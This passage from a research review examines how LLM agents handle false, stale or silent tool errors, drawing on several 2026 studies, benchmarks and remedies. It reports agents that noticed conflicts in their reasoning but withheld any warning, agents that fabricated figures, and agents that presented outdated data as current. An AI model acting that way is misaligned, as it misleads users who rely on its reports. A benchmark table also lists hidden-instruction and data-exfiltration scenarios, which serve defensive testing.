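An agent that relies on a search result over its own memory is usually right to do so. Yang and colleagues gave six of their models search results that contained the correct answer, and these models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, compared with about 53% from memory alone. A real search engine would help somewhat less, because its results don't always contain the correct answer. Still, as long as most results are true, a model that ignored search results would get far more questions wrong than one that accepted them all.

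The override rate addresses part of this objection. It counts only questions for which the model had a right answer of its own, and agents still adopted more than half of the plausible search results on those questions. But it doesn't show that the model had good reason to prefer its own answer. A model can be right on two tries out of three without being sure, and up to five web pages that agree are fairly strong evidence. In ordinary use, some of those pages would probably have had the right answer.

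Overrides are hardest to judge when the facts can change. Suppose a model correctly names the holder of a sporting record without searching, then finds several pages that name someone else. Switching to the new name may be sensible, because somebody could have broken the record since the model's training ended months ago, but the override rate counts the switch as a failure. Facts that never change can't be explained this way, yet their override rate was 53.9%, close to the 56.1% for facts that change fast. All 14 models correctly answered without searching that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading false search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit. Changing facts can therefore explain some of the overrides in search, but probably not most of them.

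A similar defence applies to trusting the code executor. Python almost never gets a multiplication wrong, while these models got about 15% of calculations wrong when working alone. If the two answers differ by 3%, the model's is more likely to be the wrong one. This defence is much weaker when the executor's result has the wrong sign or is ten times too large, because a rough estimate is then enough to reveal the error.

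Teaching agents to distrust tools in general would also cause errors. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools to solve mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model sided with its own reasoning. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they do not show whether the model or the tool is right more often, but they do show that agents can err by trusting either one. The better response to a conflict is to look for further evidence and, if there is none, to tell the user about the conflict.

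### Longer tasks and two false tools at once

The main tasks are simple, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test on harder ones. On questions that require several linked facts, agents adopted 58.9% of the false search results, with an override rate of 47.3%. On math word problems, both rates were about 21%. Both were highest on multiple-choice questions about long texts, where a sub-agent gave the agent a reading report. Agents adopted the false answer in 94.7% of runs, and the override rate was 91.9%. That override rate probably overstates how often agents gave up an answer they knew, because some of their correct answers without the report were probably lucky guesses. The models got only 40.3% of the questions right without it, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

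Six models also worked on 54 problems that required two tools. The agent had to find a literary fact with web search or a sub-agent, look up the fact's assigned number in a table, and use the code executor to calculate with that number. The researchers then made both tools return plausible false results.

| Tools | Accuracy, both correct | Accuracy, both false | Adoption of false fact | Adoption of false calculation |
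|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and code executor | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Sub-agent and code executor | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% |

Either error alone makes the final number wrong. If agents resisted each false result independently, the adoption rates imply that about 0.374 × 0.473, or 18%, of answers would be correct when search and the executor were both wrong, and 23% when the sub-agent and the executor were. Both estimates are close to the measured accuracy, but they are rough because the adoption rates cover only runs in which the agent received the false result. The agents don't seem to have become more suspicious when both tools were wrong. A task with more steps would give them more chances to go wrong, even if they resisted each false result fairly well.

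### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues next tested whether it matters how false information reaches the model. Six models received the plausible false content from a tool, in the user's message, or under a heading that labeled it background context.

| Source of the false content | From a tool | From the user | As context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
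| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

False search results and summaries had about the same effect whether they came from the user's message or a tool call. But for calculations, the models gave the false number as their answer in 40.2% of runs when it came from their own program, and hardly ever when a user stated it.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that models give special authority to tool results, because the conditions also differ in other ways. With the executor, the instructions told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so an agent that reports the tool's output has followed them. When the number is in the user's message, the model has no tool and must either do the arithmetic or take the user's word. The researchers acknowledge that tool access and the structure of the exchange varied. The 38-point gap therefore reflects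 the combined effect of all the differences between the conditions.

Claude Opus 5 seemed to prefer tool results in two of Bronder's tests but not in a third, which is another reason for caution. In the first two, the model often gave a false colour code from a tool result (14 of 24 runs, then 7 of 24) but never one from an earlier assistant message. In the third, Bronder announced two records in advance and put both in the same message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 runs when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from the text.

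One explanation that fits both studies is that the source matters most when the model could work out the answer itself. A model cannot work out a made-up colour code or the contents of a paper it hasn't read, so it uses the information it is given. It can do a sum, but may rely on a calculator if it has one. If so, tests that place a false number in the prompt, as the 2024 calculator study did, may greatly underestimate how often newer models would accept the same number from a tool.

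### Conflicts that agents notice but do not report

Yang and colleagues found that agents that pass on a false result have often noticed a problem. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned false results, as if to check them. The researchers then examined the reasoning that six models produced just before their final answers, in runs where the models adopted a plausible false result.

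The clearest evidence comes from the two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available. The smaller one adopted a false calculation in 355 runs. Its reasoning referred to a conflict in 312 of them and contained the right value in 259, but none of its final answers contained a warning to the user. When the larger model adopted a false calculation, its reasoning referred to a conflict in 96.0% of runs and its final answer contained a warning in 6.9%. In search, the smaller and larger models' reasoning referred to a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs in which they adopted a false answer, with one warning across those 1,401 runs.

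These counts are somewhat high, because a remark about rounding or formatting also counts as a conflict. There is much less evidence on the other four models. OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and only 43 of the 519 search runs with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite had one. The summaries for GPT-5.4-mini mention a conflict in 4.1% of the executor runs, but a summary may omit doubts that appear in the full reasoning.

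Across search and the code executor, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning. More than half of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the share was 1.5%. The agents had instructions to put the answer on a fixed last line, but they could add a warning above it. Leaving out the warning is harder to defend than adopting the false result. An agent may have good reasons to trust Python over its own arithmetic, but a sentence about the disagreement would take almost no effort and would let the user decide whether to check.

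Other studies have also found that models act on information they doubt. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices, such as payment demands and schedule changes. They asked five models to rate how credible each notice was and then to act on it with simulated tools. Depending on the model, the models still took the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, the rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average. Asking a model to rate a notice first therefore seems to make it more careful, but often not enough to prevent the harmful action.

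In the shopping tasks of *RITE*, agents that noticed a false value completed 66% of their tasks when they called the tool again and 39% when they did not. The second call never returned the same false value in this test. Some agents that called again and still failed had obtained usable evidence but then lost it, for example by replacing it with a rule of their own.

Li and colleagues examined what agents tell users after a business data service silently returns nothing. In 28% of cases the agent said without hedging that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried another search value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, but never recovered the data. One agent dropped the search filter and received a count of 42,619,384 unfiltered records, which was a new silent error.

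### Prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the agent's instructions on six models. In the "compare" prompt, they asked the agent to compare the result with what it already knows and with the task's requirements. In "verify", they asked for one substantially different check if the result conflicts with that knowledge. In "disclose", they asked the agent to tell the user about competing claims and explain which one it used. Each cell in the table gives the agent's accuracy when results are correct, followed by the rate at which it adopts plausible false ones.

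| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The researchers recommend "verify", which reduced adoption with every tool and barely lowered accuracy. "Compare" reduced adoption further for search and summaries but also made agents reject some correct information. Most of the accuracy loss in search came from a single model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model received the false answer in only 204 of 418 runs under "compare", against 381 under "verify", which suggests that it often answered from memory without searching. The researchers judged "disclose" by adoption and accuracy, so it is unclear how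 much the prompt increased the number of warnings.

The effect of "verify" varied widely between models. With the code executor, it lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points but had no detectable effect on Gemma-4-31B. In search, it clearly helped only two of the six models. The experiment's design also limited how much "verify" could help, because a second search returned more rewritten pages and a new program ran on the same faulty executor. The prompt could help only if the agent then trusted its own knowledge or thought of a test that exposed the fault. The benefit could be larger in real use, where a second source might well be correct.

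Stronger warnings can have larger drawbacks. Kanaan and colleagues warned models in advance that they might encounter misleading information. The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. *RITE* tests an extra step in which the agent considers whether each tool result is trustworthy before using it. With this step, three models noticed more errors and queried the tool again more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

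A tool provider could instead label its results. Yang and colleagues added either a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating to the false search results, and told the agents to take it into account. A "low" reliability label reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label reduced it only to 74.9%. Source labels reduced it by three or four points, but agents treated Reuters and Reddit almost identically. The labels had no significant effect when agents weren't told to consider them.

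So agents adopted about 70% of the false results even when these were labeled as having low reliability. The researchers tested labels only on false results, so we don't know how much harm a "low" label does when the result is correct. Bronder's first test suggests that it could do a lot. A version of the record with an "unchecked" status and other cautions produced 15 false answers in 24 runs, one more than the plain record. When the record was true, correct answers fell from 11 of 12 with the plain record to 3 of 12 with the cautions. The numbers are small, and the two versions differed in several ways. A more basic problem is that the provider has to know which results are unreliable, and it usually doesn't when an error is silent.

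### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained the models themselves on the search task, using four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate successful runs. One version used only runs with correct search results, and a "recovery" version added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a false result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same false result and trains the model to prefer the one that resists it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model generate several answers and rewards the correct ones. Its training included both true and false search results.

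The table shows the change in accuracy with correct results, followed by the change in the adoption rate, both in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

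Only DPO lowered adoption of false results in all three models with little loss of accuracy, and in two of them the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate and more likely to adopt false results, possibly because Qwen3-30B had generated the training examples for all three models. The training sets were also small, with 258 runs for the larger fine-tuning set and 327 pairs for DPO, so training on a larger scale might still work. A fifth method, which trains a model on a teacher model's judgements of the first model's answers, did even worse. It reduced Gemma-4-12B's accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and slightly increased adoption of false ones.

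Kanaan and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones. The models then took fewer harmful actions in response to real scams and false claims that were not in the training data. The protection was weaker when the researchers did not first ask for a credibility rating, and how much the training impaired the handling of legitimate requests depended on the model.

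Yang and colleagues recorded three models' activations (the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text) just after the code executor returned its first result. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from these activations whether the result was true or false. Given one true and one false result, the probes would rank them correctly at least 99.3% of the time, even though the models had accepted both. The probes also worked on problems that were not in their training data.

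This does not prove that the models "knew" the results were false, because the probes may have picked up something more superficial. For example, the sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three decimal places, but the altered sum may have many more. Even so, the models had information that separated true results from false ones, and they didn't use it to correct their answers.

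The researchers tried steering the models to use it. They calculated the average difference between the activations after false and after true results, and added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. With a small multiple, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy with false results rose from 23% to 29%, while its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. With the largest multiple, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell to 10%.

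Steering worked less well on the other two models. The same small multiple lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate by three points, but its accuracy with false results fell from 17% to 7%. Steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model more likely to accept tool results, raised that accuracy to as much as 36%. With GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell steadily as steering grew stronger, but mostly because more runs ended without a usable answer. The direction that separates true from false results evidently does not simply control how readily a model accepts them.

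These remedies are meant to help an agent handle a false result when it has little other evidence. Bronder also tested Claude Opus 5 with a second tool that could look up the correct colour code. The model called it in all 144 conversations and never gave the false code in the 96 that contained one. The instructions invited the model to check, and the second tool was free to use and always right, so agents in ordinary use would probably do worse.

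## Explicit errors and silent errors compared in multi-step tasks

In Yang and colleagues' main tests, a false tool result usually determined the final answer. Longer tasks are less predictable because a false value may affect many later steps or none, and the agent may later find the correct value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared explicit and silent errors in such tasks by introducing one fault into each run.

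### One fault per run

The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models call tools. In each task, a user makes several requests (typically five) that involve a simulated system, such as a file system, a trading account or a car. The simulation stores its state, such as the files in a folder, so a program can check what the agent changed.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a counterpart that does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. A second set of runs, in which the Claude models received an extra instruction, brought the total to 1,920.

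Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. With the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type. For example, the program changed a number by 20% to 60% or dropped an item from a list. It changed only what the agent read, so the agent might read that a car had 14 gallons of fuel when the simulated tank still held 10. Each fault occurred only once, and all later calls worked normally. Kraishan excluded the 226 runs in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

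### Noticing, replanning and recovering

Two agents can fail the same task for different reasons. One overlooks a false value, while the other sees the problem but can't find a way around it. Kraishan therefore scored three things separately:

- An agent noticed the fault if it treated the result as a problem in what it said next.
- It replanned if its next action used a different tool or different arguments.
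- It recovered if the simulation ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

Another model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault, without knowing which runs contained one. It agreed with Kraishan's own labels in 85.9% of 92 runs. Kraishan counted a run as a recovery only if every field of its final state matched the same model's fault-free run. This keeps the model's general weaknesses out of the comparison, but a "recovered" run may still be wrong, because the fault-free run may not have reached the correct state either.

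Measurements of how often agents notice faults and recover from them need a baseline from runs without faults. Agents sometimes report a problem when a tool has worked correctly, and two fault-free runs of the same task can end differently because the model's choices vary. Kraishan measured how often each happens.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
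|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

### The gap in noticing

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the wrong values. They noticed all three types of explicit error at almost the same rate, even though the types call for different responses. A timeout may only need a retry, for example, but a missing tool requires a new plan. The best comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, because both typically occurred at the second tool call.

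The 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values the agents recognised. If they would have complained about 26.8% of results anyway, they recognised only about 44% of the wrong values:

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors. The correction is only approximate, partly because Kraishan measured the baseline in the middle of the fault-free runs, while most wrong values appeared near the start.

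Agents couldn't have caught every wrong value. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but an incorrect reading of 14 gallons in a 20-gallon tank looks normal. A shortened list is just as hard to recognise if the agent has never seen the full one. Some of the gap between explicit and silent errors therefore exists because agents lacked evidence of the error, not because they were careless.

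Newer models show a similar gap. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks. Even with a prompt that warned them about tool failures, the agents recovered from about 81% of explicit errors and 28% of silent ones when the fault affected a single call. When the fault was permanent, the rates were 38% and 18%.

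*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* provides evidence that the content of the result causes much of this difference. In one experiment, the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35.2% of runs when they received part of the data, but in 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. In another test, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

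### Reasoning models

In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models detected fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, even though they spend more time on each step, but they changed their approach more often after a fault. The table shows the difference between each reasoning model and its counterpart in percentage points, with explicit and silent faults combined.

| Model family | Noticed | Replanned | Recovered |
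|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The overall differences in noticing and replanning are statistically significant, but the difference in recovery is not. Qwen accounts for much of the pattern. The Claude result on noticing depends on the choice of statistical model. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

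The scoring may also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent expressed it, so an agent that recognised a problem and changed its plan without saying so would count as replanning without noticing. Such cases would produce the pattern in the table, but the experiment can't show how often they occurred.

In two other experiments, however, step-by-step reasoning helped. It made Yang and colleagues' Qwen models less likely to adopt false results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, making agents act without first writing out their reasoning raised the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 25.6% of faulted runs, and from 38% to 52% when the data was truncated. These experiments mostly switched reasoning on or off in the same model, whereas two of Kraishan's three pairs consist of separately released models that may differ in other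 ways. Reasoning probably helps a given model catch some false results, but choosing the reasoning version of a model doesn't guarantee better detection.

### Asking the agent to check each result

For the Claude pair, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. This made no detectable difference. The agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

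A short disclaimer had worked much better in Sun and colleagues' calculator study. Kraishan suggests this is because the calculator models judged a single output, while these agents had to spot a problem partway through a longer plan. An agent that has never seen the car's fuel level also has no particular expectation to compare a reading with.

More detailed instructions can help some models. Zhu and colleagues prompted agents to consider whether the fields were present, the values reasonable and the types suitable for the next step. They also told agents that other combinations of tools might work, and to stop and explain if none did. With temporary silent errors, this prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. ToolMaze's silent errors include physically impossible values and irrelevant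 answers, which are easier for an attentive agent to notice than a moderately altered number.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that telling agents never to make up a value reduced wrong answers after explicit errors, but not after truncated data. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think it is breaking the rule.

### Why the final states barely changed

The wrong values did little measurable damage to the final state in Kraishan's tasks. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate. An unnoticed false result therefore does not always do serious damage. Someone who compared each faulted run with a single fault-free run, without measuring how much fault-free runs vary, would have blamed the fault for many differences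 it did not cause.

However, the design made recovery relatively easy because the fault happened once, usually early, and any later call to the same tool returned the correct result. Recovery would be harder if the fault persisted or also corrupted the results the agent used for checking. Nine in ten of the incorrect outputs in Iannillo and colleagues' bug reports were permanent.

The final state also doesn't record what the agent told the user. If an agent reads 14 gallons, reports 14 gallons and does nothing else, the simulated tank still holds 10, so the run counts as a recovery even though the agent gave the user the wrong amount. Kraishan makes the same point about values that an agent reads but never writes.

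The measure is also too noisy to rule out modest harm. The 95% interval for agreement between fault-free runs is 53.1% to 73.2%. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) provides another sign that the measure is insensitive. Woo and colleagues reused Kraishan's 24 tasks to test clearer ways of presenting error messages. Their method raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 10 to 14 points, but had no measurable effect on the final states in Kraishan's tasks. A program that gave the agent advice matched to the exact type of fault did no better on those tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change the outcome of a whole task.

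A single silent error does much more damage when the answer depends on it. *RITE* uses 167 shopping cases designed that way. Ten models received the same history up to a chosen point, followed by a correct value, a false value or an explicit failure, and then continued the task. Each model completed between 72% and 83% of its tasks with correct values, 28% to 40% with false values, and 51% to 56% with explicit failures. As in Kraishan's tasks, the agents could have recovered by calling the tool again.

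Even in *RITE*, some false values had no practical effect. In one case, the average viewing time was 64 seconds in one version and 77 in the other, but both exceeded the 60-second threshold that decided the next step. An LLM judge found that the false value would change the outcome in 87.4% of the cases. The share in Kraishan's tasks is unknown but was probably much lower, which would explain most of the difference between the two studies.

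Early errors are not necessarily safer than late ones. In *RITE*, agents noticed early errors about twice as often as late ones (26% against 12%) but completed fewer of the tasks that contained them (31% against 40%), perhaps because more of the remaining work depended on the false value. This comparison is weak because there were only 13 late cases.

### Replaying a run with one changed result

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers test how their own agent would handle a fault when using MCP servers, and whether a proposed fix would work. AgentCheck first runs the agent with working tools and records every result. It then repeats the task, replaying the recorded results with one of them changed. If the agent departs from its original path, its new calls go to the live tools. The developer can then add a fix and run the agent a third time with the same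 fault.

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents on all of them. The table shows the average number of scenarios passed out of ten.

| Group | Fault | Average passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout | 8.6 |
| | Server error | 9.4 |
| | Permission denied | 8.8 |
| | Renamed or missing field | 10.0 |
| Data quality | Stale value | 5.0 |
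| | Contradictory values from two tools | 5.2 |
| | Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| | Empty result without an error | 4.2 |
| Security | Hidden instruction in a result | 10.0 |
| | Hidden instruction in a tool description | 9.2 |
| | Fabricated fact | 9.8 |
| | Instruction to send data to an attacker | 7.8 |

An agent passed a scenario if it handled the fault properly, for example by reporting a timeout without making up the missing data, or by warning that a figure might be out of date. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the most scenarios, 105 of 120, and Llama 3.3 70B passed the fewest, 77. GPT-4.1 mini passed 89, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 in each of two agent setups. Every agent did worst on data quality. Together they passed 92% each of the execution and security scenarios, but just under 48% of the data-quality scenarios. Even DeepSeek passed only 29 of its 40 data-quality scenarios.

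The near-perfect score on fabricated facts is surprising, since agents adopted most of the plausible false search results in Yang and colleagues' experiment. AgentCheck's false claims may have been easier to recognise, or its automatic checks, which look for fixed patterns, may have missed cases where agents accepted them. A separate judge model flagged about half of all runs as accepting the faulty data, but it tends to overcount. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis. Still, the low scores on data quality fit the gap found by Kraishan and by Zhu and colleagues in very different tasks.

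### An outdated census figure

In one AgentCheck scenario, the user asks for India's current population and specifies that they need the most recent figure. In the normal run, the tool returns a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. In the faulted run, it returns the 2011 census figure of 1,210,569,573, with the year in a separate field.

Llama and both Gemini agents presented the 2011 figure as current, understating the population by about 219 million. DeepSeek pointed out that the census was not current and added the 2024 estimate. GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure.

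A stale value differs from most other silent errors because it was once correct. The number comes from a real census and would correctly answer a question about India's population in 2011, but not this user's question. To recognise the problem, an agent has to read the year, remember that the user wants a current figure and know that populations change substantially in 13 years.

*RITE* lists stale values as an error type but leaves them out of its tests, because an agent can't recognise that a value is old without earlier or dated evidence. Even with information about a value's age, an agent may still act on it. *TRAP* (2026) describes a small test in which an agent received a very old tool result in a later task. The agent acted on the result in all ten trials when the researchers hid the result's age, and in six of ten when a field explicitly marked it as very stale.

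### What retries and schema handling can repair

Mazumder and Lia tested several remedies on Llama, the weakest agent. Each is a wrapper, which is code that sits between the agent and its tools. One repeats failed calls, another (schema-aware handling) deals with the structure of results, and a third scans results for planted instructions. The table shows how many of ten scenarios Llama passed, with all the remedies combined in the last column.

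| Fault | No remedy | Retries | Schema handling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Stale value | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory values | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Retries repaired every timeout, server error and permission problem but made almost no difference to the four data-quality faults. Small differences in this table mean little, because Llama's results without a remedy were different in the main comparison. There it passed eight server-error scenarios instead of five, and one different-question scenario instead of three. The increase from three to ten with timeouts is too large for this variation to explain.

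Agents do well with permission problems in AgentCheck partly because the test changes only one call, so the second attempt works. A real server that denies access will usually deny it again, so the agent needs new credentials or another source. Retries can also duplicate actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried often repeated completed actions, and that a wrapper that checked the state first reduced these duplicates.

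A retry wrapper acts on a signal such as a timeout or an error code. The 2011 census result has neither, so the wrapper passes it on. Repeating the call would return the same outdated figure, which would also pass a schema check.

A wrapper that checks only the current result lacks the information it needs to catch these errors. Rejecting the census figure would require the user's question and a rule about how recent the data must be. Finding a contradiction between two tools would require the earlier result and a way to tell that both results describe the same thing. Detecting an answer to the wrong question would require comparing the answer with the question. An empty result is easier to catch because it is visibly empty, which may be why the combined remedies raised that score from one to seven.

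Giving a wrapper information about normal results can help agents handle silent errors. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a wrapper that learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that one date never comes after another. When a result breaks a rule, the wrapper adds a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent errors, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, the warning did not help without the list of tools, so knowing that a result was suspicious was apparently not enough for these agents.

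The learned rules also miss many faults. When the researchers injected faults modelled on real incidents, the wrapper flagged 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that were in plausible text. The 2011 census figure would probably pass too, since it is a positive number in the right field. A rule that the year must be recent would catch it, but would also raise a false alarm whenever a user asked about 2011.

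## When a wrong tool is worse than no tool

In the shopping tasks of *RITE*, agents did better when a tool openly failed than when it returned a false value. Many experiments leave out this kind of comparison and measure only how far an agent's score falls when false results replace true ones, so they don't show whether the agent would have done better without the tool's evidence. Suppose an agent scores 80 with a working tool and 50 with a faulty one. The faulty tool is still worth having if the agent would score 30 without any evidence, but the developer should switch it off if the agent would score 65.

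### True, absent and misleading evidence

In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to eight steps to search a collection of Wikipedia pages, look up passages and give an answer. The instructions, available actions and model settings were the same in every run, and only the text returned by the tool differed. The tool returned the evidence the agent had asked for in some runs, paragraphs from other pages in others, and no evidence in the rest. The wrong paragraphs were real Wikipedia text, falsely presented as the result of the agent's search.

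The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one page, and FEVER, where the agent has to check a claim. In a smaller pilot, an agent solved math word problems with a calculator that was off by about 10%. HotpotQA results are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other results are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
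|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Math with calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading evidence was worse than none in every row. GPT-4o scored higher without evidence than Qwen2.5-7B did with true evidence, but slightly lower than Qwen when the evidence was misleading. These are older models, and the GPT-4o and calculator tests used only 100 questions each. The experiment helps isolate a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often an agent of late 2026 would fail.

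Even the agents with the lowest scores probably didn't believe everything they read. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it often seems to have kept searching until it ran out of steps. Random guessing among FEVER's three labels would be right about a third of the time, so scores of 11.0 and 3.1 suggest that many agents either gave no usable answer or decided they had too little information, which is a reasonable conclusion from irrelevant paragraphs. Some of the harm was therefore wasted effort, which a user may mind less than a confident false answer.

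Zhang and colleagues also tested more plausible errors by restricting Qwen2.5-7B's searches to HotpotQA's distractors, which are pages on related topics that don't contain the supporting facts. The model scored 9.5, still less than half its score without evidence. When the researchers made the search return the right supporting pages, the score with true evidence rose to 54.9 but the other two scores hardly changed, so a weak search engine doesn't explain the pattern either.

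Qwen2.5-7B recovered well when only the first search returned a distractor page and later searches worked normally, scoring 39.1 compared with 22.3 without evidence. This fits Kraishan's finding that a single early fault often leaves the final state unchanged. It is harder to reconcile with another test by Zhang and colleagues, in which corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to the same model. The two tests may have used different kinds of wrong result. GPT-4o coped much better with one corrupted result, but not with a long series of them.

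### Break-even reliability

The three scores are enough to estimate how often a tool has to be right to be worth using. Zhang and colleagues don't make this estimate, so the calculation below is new, based on their numbers.

Let $C$ be the agent's score with true evidence, $F$ its score with no evidence (the fallback) and $W$ its score with wrong evidence. Suppose a share $q$ of runs receives only true evidence and all the others receive only misleading evidence. The tool breaks even when the average score equals the fallback:

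$$qC + (1-q)W = F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{F-W}{C-W}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, $q$ is (22.3 − 4.7)/(44.8 − 4.7), or about 0.44. For GPT-4o it is (52.7 − 2.8)/(65.8 − 2.8), or about 0.79. So a search tool that misled the model in half of all runs would help Qwen but hurt GPT-4o.

The stronger model needs a more reliable tool because true evidence helps it less and misleading evidence hurts it more. True evidence adds 13.1 points to GPT-4o's fallback score, but misleading evidence subtracts 49.9, so it takes almost four runs with true evidence to offset one with misleading evidence. Qwen gains 22.5 points from true evidence and loses 17.6 from misleading evidence. Llama-3.1-8B can answer almost nothing without evidence, so it breaks even with a tool that returns true evidence only about 7% of the time.

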